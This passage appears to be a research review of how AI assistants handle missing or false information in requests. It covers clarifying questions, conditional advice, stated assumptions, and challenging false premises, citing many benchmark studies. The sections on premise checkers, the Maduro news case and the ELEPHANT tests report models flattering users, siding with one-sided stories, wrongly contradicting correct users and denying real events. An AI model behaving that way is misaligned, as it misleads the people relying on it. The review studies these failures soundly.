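| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

On the MCP-Atlas tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through raised the success rate from 0.40 to 0.78. Learning it 30% of the way through gave only about a quarter of that gain, and learning it halfway through gave just over a tenth. These results come from only 18 pairings of a task with a model.

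The other tasks don't show the same pattern. Agents mostly failed the office tasks even with complete requests, and when they learned the goal made no clear difference. In the code repairs, learning the goal helped a lot even 90% of the way through, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. Most of the researchers' figures don't support their claim that clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking.

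The paper concludes that missing inputs, such as which data source to use, can wait until about halfway through a task. The evidence for this is weak on the MCP-Atlas tasks, where the success rate was 0.33 without the input, 0.46 when the agent received it 10% of the way through, and 0.36 at either 30% or 50%. Most of the benefit was therefore lost by 30%. It may still make sense for the agent to look for a data source before asking about it, because it might find the right one. There is less to gain from waiting to ask about the goal, which is often only in the user's head.

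In the separate sessions where the agents could ask questions, GPT-5.2 first asked one 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% of the way through, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers consider this much too late for questions about goals. But these sessions used the office tasks, where learning the goal didn't clearly help at any point, so the evidence that the models asked too late comes from other kinds of work.

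Asking more often wasn't associated with better results either. GPT-5.2 asked questions in more than twice as many sessions as Claude, but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. GPT-5.2's questions tended to be specific, such as whether to use the first quarter of the financial year or the calendar year, while Claude's were broader. The models differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude much from this about which style of question is better.

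### Training models to ask

Researchers were studying when questions are worth asking long before today's assistants. In 1999, Eric Horvitz published principles for software that shares control with its user. As Pranav M R and colleagues recount, these included allowing for uncertainty about the user's goals and using dialogue to resolve the most important uncertainties, while considering the downsides of asking. In 2018, Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III used the value of information to rank possible clarifying questions about posts on the Stack Exchange help sites, based on how useful the answers were likely to be.

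Yang and colleagues use disagreement between models to create training examples. Five different models answer a request, and software groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy. The method marks the request as needing clarification if the entropy is at least 0.45, which takes only one answer that differs from the other four. But all five models might make the same unstated assumption, so another model separately checks whether the request is missing something important. If the two results conflict, a further model decides between them.

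To choose a question, the method generates three candidates, simulates a user's answer to each, and has the five models answer the request again with that information. It keeps the question whose answer reduces the entropy most. On one test set, a model trained with this selection step asked about the right missing fact 55% of the time, compared with 43% for a model trained without it.

The finished model, CLAIM, needs only one pass to decide whether to ask. Its decision was right 82% of the time on that test set and 65% on a broader one, compared with 56% and 53% for Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size. However, the threshold of 0.45 is the same for every request, so the same level of disagreement among five models triggers a question whether they disagree about a sandwich filling or a drug dose.

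Pranav M R and colleagues instead reward a model for what its questions uncover. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and 15 details, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. Qwen3-8B then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what the model asked. Its reward was the share of missing details that appeared in its final description. For each request, they compared 32 attempts and favoured those that scored above average, so the model gained little from details it could guess without asking.

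When allowed one question per missing detail, the original model recovered 28% of the details and the trained model recovered 78%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 15% and 14%, so the improvement came from asking and not from better guesses. Training with simulated users who might lose patience didn't help, even when the test users were impatient.

The trained models were worse at judging how many questions to ask. If they could choose when to stop, they usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. This is probably because the number of questions was fixed during training and the reward didn't penalize asking, so the models learned which questions are valuable but not when another question is worth asking.

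The improvement carried over to real people but was smaller. In a study with 76 participants, each person described three pictures to the original model and three to the trained one, and could stop answering questions at any time. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in about seven minutes instead of nine. Questioning brought the final image closer to the target by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.009 with the original, on the researchers' measure of similarity. However, the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so each question took more effort, which offset some of the benefit of answering fewer.

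These participants could answer almost any question by looking at the picture in front of them. The employee has nothing similar to consult about how the firm approves expenses, and someone who hasn't decided what they want from a Valentine's card can't look up the answer either.

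## Giving advice that depends on stated assumptions

An assistant that is missing a decisive fact can give conditional advice instead of guessing or asking. For example, an employee who reads "if your finance director sometimes approves dinners verbally, check with finance first" may realise that this describes the Monday meetings, which they hadn't thought to mention.

### What a conditional commits its speaker to

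Suppose a user writes, "I lost a civil case in a US federal court. How long do I have to appeal?" The usual limit is 30 days, but it is 60 if the United States or a federal agency is a party (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*). An assistant can say, "If you were up against a federal agency, you have 60 days," even if it thinks an agency was unlikely to be involved, because it is claiming only that the 60-day limit applies if one was.

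The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that people judge "if A, B" by adding A to their beliefs for the sake of argument and asking how likely B then is. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) sets out, confidence in the conditional should be

P(B if A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the opponent was an agency, and a 9.9% chance that the opponent was an agency and the limit is 60 days. It should then be 99% sure that if the opponent was an agency, the limit is 60 days, even though it is 90% sure that the opponent was not an agency.

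In textbook logic, by contrast, "if A, B" is true whenever A is false. An example from the Encyclopedia shows why this reading would be a bad guide for advisers. Someone is 90% sure that Sue won't get a job offer, and thinks there is only a 10% chance that she would decline one. On the textbook reading, they should be 91% sure that if Sue gets an offer she will decline it, mostly because she probably won't get one. Ramsey's test gives 10%. An assistant that used the textbook reading could be confident in almost any advice that depended on an unlikely condition.

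A conditional can also mislead when its speaker believes it. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, all the players have flu, so the match will be cancelled whatever the weather. Anyone who hears "if it rains, the match will be cancelled" will assume that it might go ahead if it stays dry. Likewise, "if you lost in Texas, you usually have 30 days" would suggest that the limit is different in other states. So a condition belongs in the advice only if the answer would be different when the condition is false.

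The assistant also has to be unsure whether the condition holds. In Taranukhin and Shwartz's version of the appeal, the user has named the Department of Veterans Affairs as the opponent, so the assistant should just say 60 days.

### Conditions and hedges

The assistant could instead reply, "You probably have 30 days," or "Deadlines vary, so speak to a lawyer." Both replies weaken the conclusion without saying what it depends on. If one in ten people who ask this lost to a federal agency, the first reply is wrong for that person, who has no way to know it. Telling people both deadlines and when each applies helps all ten, since people nearly always know whom they were in court against.

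Hedging makes more sense when the user can't observe the missing fact either. Nobody knows in advance how the appeal judges will rule, so "you'd probably lose" may be the most useful thing an assistant can say about the outcome.

Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six legal questions. One states the default rule, one is a generic disclaimer, and one gives only as much as the law supports, along with the condition under which it applies. They count the disclaimer as a failure too, because it withholds information the user could have had. They wrote the answers to test a scoring method, so the results don't show how often models give each kind of answer.

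A real reply can mix a useful condition with a generic hedge. *Objection Overruled!* (2024), a study of how people judge legal advice from lawyers and from a language model, includes a model's reply to a tenant whose landlord had agreed to a dog and later pointed to a "no pets" clause. The reply contains one useful condition, that the landlord's spoken consent may count if the tenant has evidence of it. But it ends with the hedge that the result will depend on the details of the contract, the law and the tenant's legal options, which is true of almost any contract dispute.

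### A tenant's deposit

A tenant writes, "I've moved out and my landlord is keeping £400 of my deposit for the living-room carpet. Can he do that?" A weak reply would be:

"Landlords can sometimes make deductions, depending on your contract, the carpet's age and condition, where you live and what evidence you have. Deductions should be reasonable. You may wish to seek legal advice."

Everything in this reply is true, but the tenant still doesn't know whether to dispute the £400.

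The assistant should first look for facts that would reverse its recommendation. For example, a tenant in England who is charged for a carpet can either dispute the whole amount or negotiate. Landlords there can't charge for fair wear and tear, so if ordinary use wore the carpet out, the tenant should dispute the charge. If the tenant burned a hole in it, they should probably negotiate. If the hole was there when they moved in, they should dispute the charge. The carpet's age affects how much the landlord can charge, but not whether the tenant should dispute or negotiate, so the assistant doesn't need to give separate advice for different ages.

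Next, the assistant should put the likeliest case first, so that most people can act on the first sentence. It should describe each case by something the tenant can observe. "Fair wear and tear" is a legal category, and a tenant may not know what falls under it, but they can see whether a carpet is faded or burned. The assistant should also say what would change its advice. For example:

"If the carpet is just faded or flattened where people walk, he can't charge you for it, so I'd dispute the full £400 through the deposit scheme. If it has a burn, a tear or a bad stain, he can probably keep some of the money, but not the price of a new carpet, so I'd ask how old it was and offer a share of the cost. If your move-in report or photos show the mark was already there, I'd dispute the full amount. I'm assuming you rented in England and that he put your deposit in a protection scheme, as most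 landlords there have to."

The last sentence contains two stated assumptions. A stated assumption is like conditional advice with only one case written out. One case is enough here because the pound sign suggests the user is probably in England, and adding the rules for other countries would make the reply longer for nearly everyone.

Advice can easily include the wrong conditions. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) includes a sample reply to a tenant who says their landlord has kept the deposit for three months but doesn't name a country. The reply gives the French deadlines for returning a deposit, which are one month if there is no damage and two months if there is. Both have passed, so damage doesn't affect whether the landlord is late. The country matters much more, but the reply leaves out that its advice would change if the tenant lived somewhere else.

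### Comparing conditional advice with a question

When the programmer wanted to undo a commit, the expected payoff rose to 8.2 if the assistant knew whether they had pushed it. Conditional advice can achieve the same result because the programmer picks the right case instead of telling the assistant which one applies. If answering a question lowers the payoff by 1 and reading an extra sentence lowers it by 0.3, the expected payoff is 7.9 for conditional advice and 7.2 for asking.

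This assumes everybody reads the conditions. If the advice to erase the commit comes first, people who follow it without reading the condition get an average of 1, and asking is better if more than about 10% of people do this. If the cautious advice comes first, those people get 4, and asking is better only if they make up more than about 17%. So when the most likely case is also the one where a mistake does the most damage, it may be worth putting the cautious advice first.

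Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a small model to choose between guessing, covering several cases and asking. Its reward was

Reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that covering several cases adds 40 words and improves accuracy by 30 points. If each word costs 0.1 points, the net gain is 26. A question that costs 20 points and improves accuracy just as much gains only 10. But long answers are a nuisance on a small screen or when an assistant reads them aloud. If each word costs 0.7 points, covering several cases gains only 2, and the question is better.

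On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the untrained model's accuracy was 52 when it always answered directly, 55 when it always covered several cases, and 63 when it always asked first. On ambiguous trivia questions, it scored between 14 and 16 with all three approaches. The trained model, which could choose an approach for each question, scored 66 on the documents and 20 on the trivia.

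Larger models didn't necessarily choose well without training. Berant and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash how many points it would lose for each question and each word. It covered several cases in 67% of the trivia conversations when the penalty was 0.1 points per word, and in 58% when it was 5 points. With the same increase in penalty, the trained model's rate fell from 29% to 9%.

The simulated users in these tests always knew which case they were in, so they could pick out the matching part of a longer answer. Nobody seems to have compared giving conditional advice with asking questions in a test where real people had to work out which case applied to them. Dutta and colleagues excluded answers that cover several cases from their tests, reasoning that each case can be read as a separate assumption.

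### Where conditional advice breaks down

The number of cases grows quickly with the number of unknown facts. Three independent yes-or-no facts can produce eight cases, and few people will read eight versions of the same advice. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) limit their model to five cases and suggest that asking a question may be more suitable when there are more.

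Below that limit, they prefer to label each answer with the reading it assumes. For example, a user asks a database to "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The model writes two queries, one labeled as applying the budget to both genres and the other as applying it only to thrillers. The user can then choose without comparing the code. During training, the model's reward rises as it covers more of the valid readings of an ambiguous request, but falls if it adds readings to a clear one. A correct answer with three needless alternatives scores a quarter of what it would alone.

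Sometimes the user can't tell which case applies. If a tenant who has returned the keys can't remember whether the carpet had a burn, the assistant can suggest checking old photos. If there is no way to find out, it should recommend whatever is safe in every case. For example, someone who doesn't know whether their opponent counts as a federal agency should appeal within 30 days.

An agent has to act on one case. If it is undoing a commit, it can't both erase the commit and add another that reverses it. It can check the facts, ask the user, or choose the action that is easier to undo and report what it assumed. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool that delivers code with a list of the assumptions built into it. If a developer changes an assumption, such as how the program protects stored passwords, the tool tries to rewrite only the parts that depend on it.

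The code in Wu's 180 programming tasks contained an average of 3.8 unstated assumptions per task, which is too many for a busy developer to consider every time. Assumptions about what input the program would receive appeared in 86% of the tasks and assumptions about security in only 3%, but weak password storage could matter more than all the others combined. It therefore makes sense to list the assumptions with the worst consequences first.

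Finally, a reader may remember the advice and forget the condition. *CondRelBench* (2026) reports that models, too, may extract a claim from a text but lose the condition that limits it. An assistant that summarises the carpet advice in a letter to the landlord might turn "he can't charge you if it's just faded" into "he can't charge you".

### How well models find and state conditions

In *ConditionalQA*, Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021) collected questions about long documents, where an answer may hold only under certain conditions. Models at the time were especially poor at selecting those conditions. One reason, according to *KGCaRe* (2026), which still uses these questions, is that the conditions often don't appear in the question and are scattered through different sections of the document.

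*ASQA* (2022) paired 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA with longer answers that explain the ambiguity and combine the valid short answers. One question is "Who directed Scarface?", and *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (2022) explains that Howard Hawks directed the 1932 film and Brian De Palma the 1983 one. In *CondAmbigQA* (2025), which used 200 ambiguous questions, models performed 20% better when they considered the conditions each answer depends on before responding, and supplying those conditions added another 5%.

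Models can still omit assumptions when a lot depends on them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested models on requests for help predicting risks, such as what will happen to a child if nobody intervenes. The prompt told the models to use only past cases in which nobody had intervened. This works only under certain assumptions, including that those cases don't differ from the others in ways the data doesn't record. Among answers that followed the instruction correctly, 2.4% from an initial set of models and 21% from a set of leading models stated at least one such assumption. On child welfare, 29 of Claude Opus 5.5's 30 answers did so, compared with 25 of 120 from the other leading models.

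Accuracy scores can miss this problem. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on questions about renting in New South Wales, Australia. Legal experts also judged whether its replies were trustworthy, including whether they recognised any missing fact that could change the answer. Safeguards such as checking each claim against its source raised accuracy only from 82.3% to 84.0%, but raised the share of trustworthy replies from 58.7% to 82.3%.

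The last safeguard made the system choose between answering, asking for clarification, declining and referring the user elsewhere. The system then made the right choice 89% of the time, up from 69%. Conditional advice wasn't a separate option, so the results don't show whether it would have worked as well as asking for clarification.

### Vague questions to research agents

Stating assumptions could be particularly useful for a research agent, which may run many searches before it returns a long report. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their requests by having three junior researchers use an agent called DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks. When a report wasn't what they wanted, the junior researchers rewrote and resubmitted the question.

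In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final version added information. Of these 176 first questions, 45% were missing a limit on the scope, such as a period or population, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. About a fifth lacked more than one of these. These percentages come from only three participants and could easily be different for other users.

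Wen and colleagues then had a model remove the same kinds of information from the questions in three existing tests. They gave the complete and vague versions to three agents. Another model scored each report on how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question. The table shows the agents' average scores out of 100 when all three kinds of information were removed, and how they responded to the vague questions.

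| Test | Agent | Score, complete question | Score, vague question | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 79.1 | 29.4 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 | 21.5 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0 | 33.4 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 47.7 | 30.8 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
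| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 52.4 | 37.7 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.8 | 20.7 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 45.7 | 25.8 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 39.1 | 21.4 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.1 | 25.9 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Scores fell by 26% to 65%. Removing only the scope lowered them significantly in seven of the nine combinations of test and agent. Removing only the technical terms also did so in seven, and removing only the preferences did so in four.

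The reports were about as well sourced as before for the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check. With vague questions, the share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for went from 50% to 51% for DR Tulu and from 71% to 69% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was significant. But the agents often answered a different question. In one example, the complete question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42, though a reader who checked its sources might have found nothing wrong.

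When questions were vague, the agents searched with fewer of the user's words and usually with more terms that appeared neither in the question nor in the documents they had found. So the substitute topics probably came from whatever their training had made most familiar.

Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of the four kinds of vague question, reports that stated one lost more marks than reports whose agent hadn't noticed a gap in the question. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed only the more serious gaps, while the ones they missed were often mild enough to guess correctly. If so, the reports that stated an assumption were answering harder questions.

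The scoring also couldn't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, because there was no user to correct it. An agent loses the same marks for a wrong assumption whether or not it discloses the assumption. But a doctor who reads "I'm assuming you mean bleeding from the lungs" can correct the agent in a few words, especially if the agent says this before it starts searching.

Covering several cases doesn't help if the user's own case isn't one of them. DR Tulu's score fell from 75 to 25 on a question about the nets one species of fungus uses to trap worms when the species name was replaced with "a fungus". Its answer discussed two kinds of fungal structure, one found in other worm-trapping fungi and the other in mushrooms.

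Researchers could run a fairer test by giving agents the same vague questions, telling a random half of the agents to state their assumptions before searching, and letting real users reply. They could then measure how long each group of users took to get a usable report.

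## Disagreeing when a user's description contains a false premise

A user's question or description can rest on a false premise. For example, "Why did Einstein fail maths at school?" assumes that he failed, when in fact he was good at maths, and any direct answer would imply that the assumption is true. Whether an assistant should disagree with a premise depends largely on who can know whether it is true.

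### Four premises in one message

Suppose a user in England writes: "I'm a receptionist at a dental practice and I'm resigning. My contract says six months' notice, but last week the government capped notice periods at three. I know I'll lose the holiday I've saved up, because I'm the one leaving. My manager advertised for a receptionist the day before I told her, so she was obviously planning to sack me. Can you write my resignation letter?" (The cap is invented for this example.)

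The belief about holiday is a mistake about the law, so the assistant can correct it without knowing anything about the practice. Employers in England have to pay leavers for statutory holiday they have earned but not taken, even if they resigned. The assistant should limit the correction to statutory holiday, because what happens to any holiday above the statutory minimum can depend on the contract, which it hasn't read.

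If a user says a receptionist's contract requires six months' notice, the assistant can say that this is unusual and suggest rereading the clause, in case it says six weeks. It shouldn't tell the user they are wrong, because it knows only what such contracts usually contain. If the user checks and the clause does say six months, the assistant should work with that.

The user inferred the claim about the manager from a local fact. The assistant can accept that the advert appeared the day before and still doubt the conclusion, since the practice might have wanted a second receptionist. The user knows far more about the manager than the assistant does, but can't observe her plans.

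The cap on notice periods would be a general fact, but it is newer than the assistant's training data, so the assistant should look it up. If it can't search, it should say that it doesn't know.

The assistant could write the letter and add:

"You'll be paid for the statutory holiday you've earned but not taken, even though you're the one leaving. Six months' notice is very long for a receptionist, so I'd check the clause before you send this. I can't tell whether the government has capped notice periods, so I've left your last day blank until you've looked it up. The advert may mean your manager was planning to replace you, but she could also have wanted a second receptionist, so I've left it out of the letter."

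Some premises combine a local fact with a general one. If the user had written, "People who resign here lose their holiday," that could accurately describe what the practice does. The assistant should believe that the manager refuses to pay, and explain that the law doesn't allow it.

### Research on false premises

Kaplan argued in 1978 that the right response to a question with a false premise is to deny the premise. Language models made this a practical problem because they can write fluent answers to unanswerable questions. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) examined questions marked unanswerable in an earlier dataset and found that about 21% contained an unverifiable premise. People preferred replies that explained what was wrong with the premise. The paper proposed listing a question's premises, checking each one, and explaining any that fail.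 Many later systems copied this method.

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators compared each question with the most popular reply and recorded whether the reply rejected something the question took for granted. About 25% of the questions had a false premise. One person asked how power plants store current, and the top reply said they don't. Another asked how anything can move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, but the two forces don't cancel out because they act on different objects.

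The 25% figure depends on what counts as a false premise. Other researchers using the same forum found 10%, because they left out premises that the reply rejected only in part. The annotators for CREPE also discarded questions that relied too much on personal experience. The dataset therefore mostly contains premises that a well-informed stranger could check, like the receptionist's belief about holiday, rather than ones like the notice clause.

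A second early dataset, (QA)², contains questions that people typed into search engines. One question about where the Titanic was built suggests Southampton, but the ship was built in Belfast. Half of the dataset's 570 test questions have a false premise, and *PreWoMe* (Han, Park and Lee, 2023) evaluated its method only on that half. A system that rejected every premise could do well on those questions.

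### Checkers that reject true premises

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested how these methods affect replies to ordinary questions. It used models from five families and four datasets, including CREPE, (QA)² and Cancer-Myth, a set of questions about cancer. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the tested models, graded every reply, including its own, from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the reply clearly corrected a false premise or, if the question was ordinary, just answered it. A 1 on an ordinary question meant that the reply wrongly told the user their question was mistaken.

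To find out how common false premises are in practice, Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 13% had one. They then combined the two average grades in those proportions:

Overall score = 0.13 × (grade on false premises) + 0.87 × (grade on ordinary questions)

The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash on the cancer questions without supporting documents. The overall scores come from applying this formula to the published grades.

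| Method | False premises fully corrected | Ordinary questions answered normally | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Use a prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |
| List the premises, then give feedback on them (PreWoMe) | 87% | 55% | 3.75 |
| Use a prompt tuned only on false premises | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| First decide whether the question has a false premise | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |

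The last method looks excellent on questions with false premises, but with it, 94% of people who asked ordinary questions were told they were mistaken. Under these grades, it would beat direct answering only if more than about 60% of questions had a false premise.

Wang and colleagues conclude that direct answering is the best method overall, but on these questions the prompt tuned on both kinds did just as well. It corrected many more false premises, though it answered ordinary questions slightly worse. The formula also treats a needless correction as equally bad as a missed one, which is doubtful for cancer. If missing a false premise could lead someone to skip treatment, it should count for more, which would favour the tuned prompt. The 13% is a rough figure from only 100 questions, and Wang and colleagues expect it to be higher in medicine and law.

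To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave the models individual premises and asked whether each was true. Without documents, Gemini rejected 93% of the false premises about cancer but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Letting it search the web didn't help, and step-by-step reasoning made it reject more true premises. It did better on simple facts about well-known people and things, accepting 74% of the true premises, or 76% with web search. Wang and colleagues think the models reject whatever they can't prove.

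This would be a serious problem for local knowledge, because an assistant can't verify most of what users say about their own situation. No document on the web confirms that a finance director approves dinners verbally on Mondays. None of the four datasets includes premises like that, so the results don't show how often these checkers would reject them. The checkers could easily reject them more often than they rejected true statements about cancer.

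### The base-rate problem

Even a much better checker can be wrong most of the time when it challenges someone. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a false premise. Its checker catches 80% of these and wrongly challenges 10% of the rest. It then makes 40 right corrections and 95 wrong ones, so

P(premise is false | assistant challenges it) = 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

About 70% of the users it challenges were right. This happens because there are 19 times as many ordinary questions as ones with a false premise, so a low error rate on ordinary questions still produces a lot of errors. The same checker does better where mistakes are more common:

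| Questions with a false premise | Right corrections per 1,000 questions | Wrong corrections per 1,000 questions | Share of corrections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 13% (the WildChat estimate) | 104 | 87 | 54% |
| 25% (the CREPE estimate) | 200 | 75 | 73% |

People are probably wrong more often about how physics or employment law works than about what happened at work yesterday. An assistant should therefore need stronger evidence to challenge a user's claim about their own situation than to challenge a general claim, even if both seem equally surprising.

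Whether to challenge a premise also depends on how much good a right correction does compared with the harm of a wrong one. In the 5% case, challenging everything the checker flags does more good than harm only if the good from a right correction is more than 95/40, or about 2.4, times the harm of a wrong one. Correcting a user who believes it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia does far more good than that, but correcting a user who gets the year of a film slightly wrong while asking for something similar may do none.

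The wording of a challenge also affects whether it does more good than harm. Suppose a right correction does 2 units of good and a wrong one does 1 unit of harm. Flatly contradicting everyone the checker flags gives (40 × 2) − (95 × 1) = −15. Now suppose the assistant only says that something is unusual and asks the user to check. Some users will ignore this, so assume it does half as much good when the assistant is right, but only a fifth as much harm when it is wrong. The total becomes 40 − 19 = 21. So a suspicion too weak to justify "that's wrong" can still justify "that's longer than usual, so it's worth checking the clause".

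A second check can make a flat correction reasonable. Suppose the assistant looks up each suspicious premise in a source that is as accurate as the checker but makes different mistakes. It would then keep about 32 of the 40 right corrections and only about 10 of the 95 wrong ones, so 77% of the remaining corrections would be right. Asking the same model twice would help much less, because it would probably repeat its mistakes. For local facts, the second source usually has to be the user or a document the user can paste.

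### Events after training

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity wrote that "the premise of your question is not supported by credible reporting" and suggested that any such claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make this mistake.

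*Wired* used a version of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2024, sixteen months before the raid. If a US invasion had happened in 2023, that data would have contained thousands of reports of it, so finding none would be strong evidence that it never happened. But the data could not have contained reports of a raid in 2026, so their absence was not evidence against the raid. The question itself was some evidence that the raid had happened, because people are much more likely to ask about a president's capture after it happens than before.

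*Wired* called these replies expected behaviour for chatbots whose training data is out of date. CJR disagreed, because the companies advertise that their chatbots can search the web. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. The model had probably not been retrained in two days, so the fault was more likely in how the system decides when to search. Perplexity told *Wired* that it had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it. A question that contains a surprising claim should get a more careful search.

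An assistant shouldn't believe every report of a dramatic event either. In *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, Dirga (2026) found that many widely shared pictures of the arrest were fakes made with AI. A user who described one of them would have been wrong about the picture even though the capture did happen.

Anthropic's instructions for Claude of 1 September 2026 give the end of June 2026 as the limit of Claude's reliable knowledge, and tell it neither to confirm nor to deny later claims that it can't verify without search. If someone asks about current events or who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, say it may be out of date, and point to web search. The instructions also include the current date, so Claude can work out how much time has passed since its training data ended.

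This rule would have stopped the assistant from saying "That didn't happen", but saying only "I can't confirm that" doesn't help the receptionist much. The assistant can add that three months' notice is enough if the cap is in force and covers existing contracts, and that otherwise the contract's six months applies. It can also recognize some false claims about last week without knowing the news. If a user says that a company started selling a perpetual motion machine on Tuesday, the assistant may not know whether the company did, but it can say that the machine won't work.

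### Hearing one side of a conflict

A user who describes a quarrel they were in is usually a better source than the assistant on who said what. But they are also one of the parties, so they can leave out what they said first without meaning to mislead anyone, and the assistant can't ask the other person.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models side with whoever is telling the story. The test used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that none of these writers were. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. In one post, a daughter refuses to help her mother after the mother tells her "you know nothing", and in the rewrite the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it.

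Each model read the two versions separately and could only reply that the writer was or wasn't at fault. On average, the 11 models found neither person at fault in 48% of the pairs. The rate was lowest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both at 15%, and highest for a small Llama model, at 68%. GPT-5's rate was 22%.

These figures probably overstate the problem. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Alexis Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If the rewrite left out the insult, a model that cleared the mother might just have been judging the story it was given. Using only pairs with faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it was still substantial.

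A model could also get a high score by being lenient with everyone. One that cleared 70% of writers at random would clear both sides in 49% of pairs without favouring anyone. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the conflict. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's didn't fall. So the models may have been following a one-sided story more than flattering the person who told it. In that case, training a model not to flatter users might do little good, and teaching it to consider what the story might leave out would help more.

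*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and 1,000 of the pairs. It compared the companies' chat websites with their APIs, which developers use to build a model into their own software. The table shows how often each model cleared both people.

| Model | Through the API | On the chat website |
|---|---|---|
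| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models gave more one-sided verdicts on their websites than through the API. Flawed rewrites can't easily explain the difference, because the website and API tests used the same pairs. Klem and Peters suggest that the companies' standing instructions may make the models warmer on the websites, but they couldn't see or vary those instructions. They also suggest that DeepSeek's reversal may partly reflect Chinese culture, but that seems unlikely because the same company runs both versions.

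Most users want a more nuanced answer than "at fault" or "not at fault". *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined free-form replies to ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has been cold in two meetings for no stated reason. Only 9 of the 72 replies left the question open. The models built up the storyteller's interpretation in 36% of replies to first-person accounts and 19% of replies to third-person ones.

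Some replies made the opposite mistake. When a student worried that a teacher didn't think much of them, Claude said they were "probably reading too much into it" and offered its own explanation. Claude had less evidence about the teacher than the student did, so it had no basis for being more confident. The study was small, used models from early 2025, and relied on one person's coding. Its standard was also strict, since a reply failed if it recommended any action that assumed a particular interpretation. Even so, the study shows that disagreeing with a user can be as unfounded as agreeing.

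### Is it presumptuous to disagree?

One might object that an assistant shouldn't challenge people's accounts of their own lives, since it has read only a paragraph about a job the user has done for years. The receptionist may distrust the manager for good reasons that would take an hour to explain, such as a tone of voice or the way a colleague left last year. Others often doubt people who complain of mistreatment, and an assistant that asks about the manager's side may feel like one more doubter.

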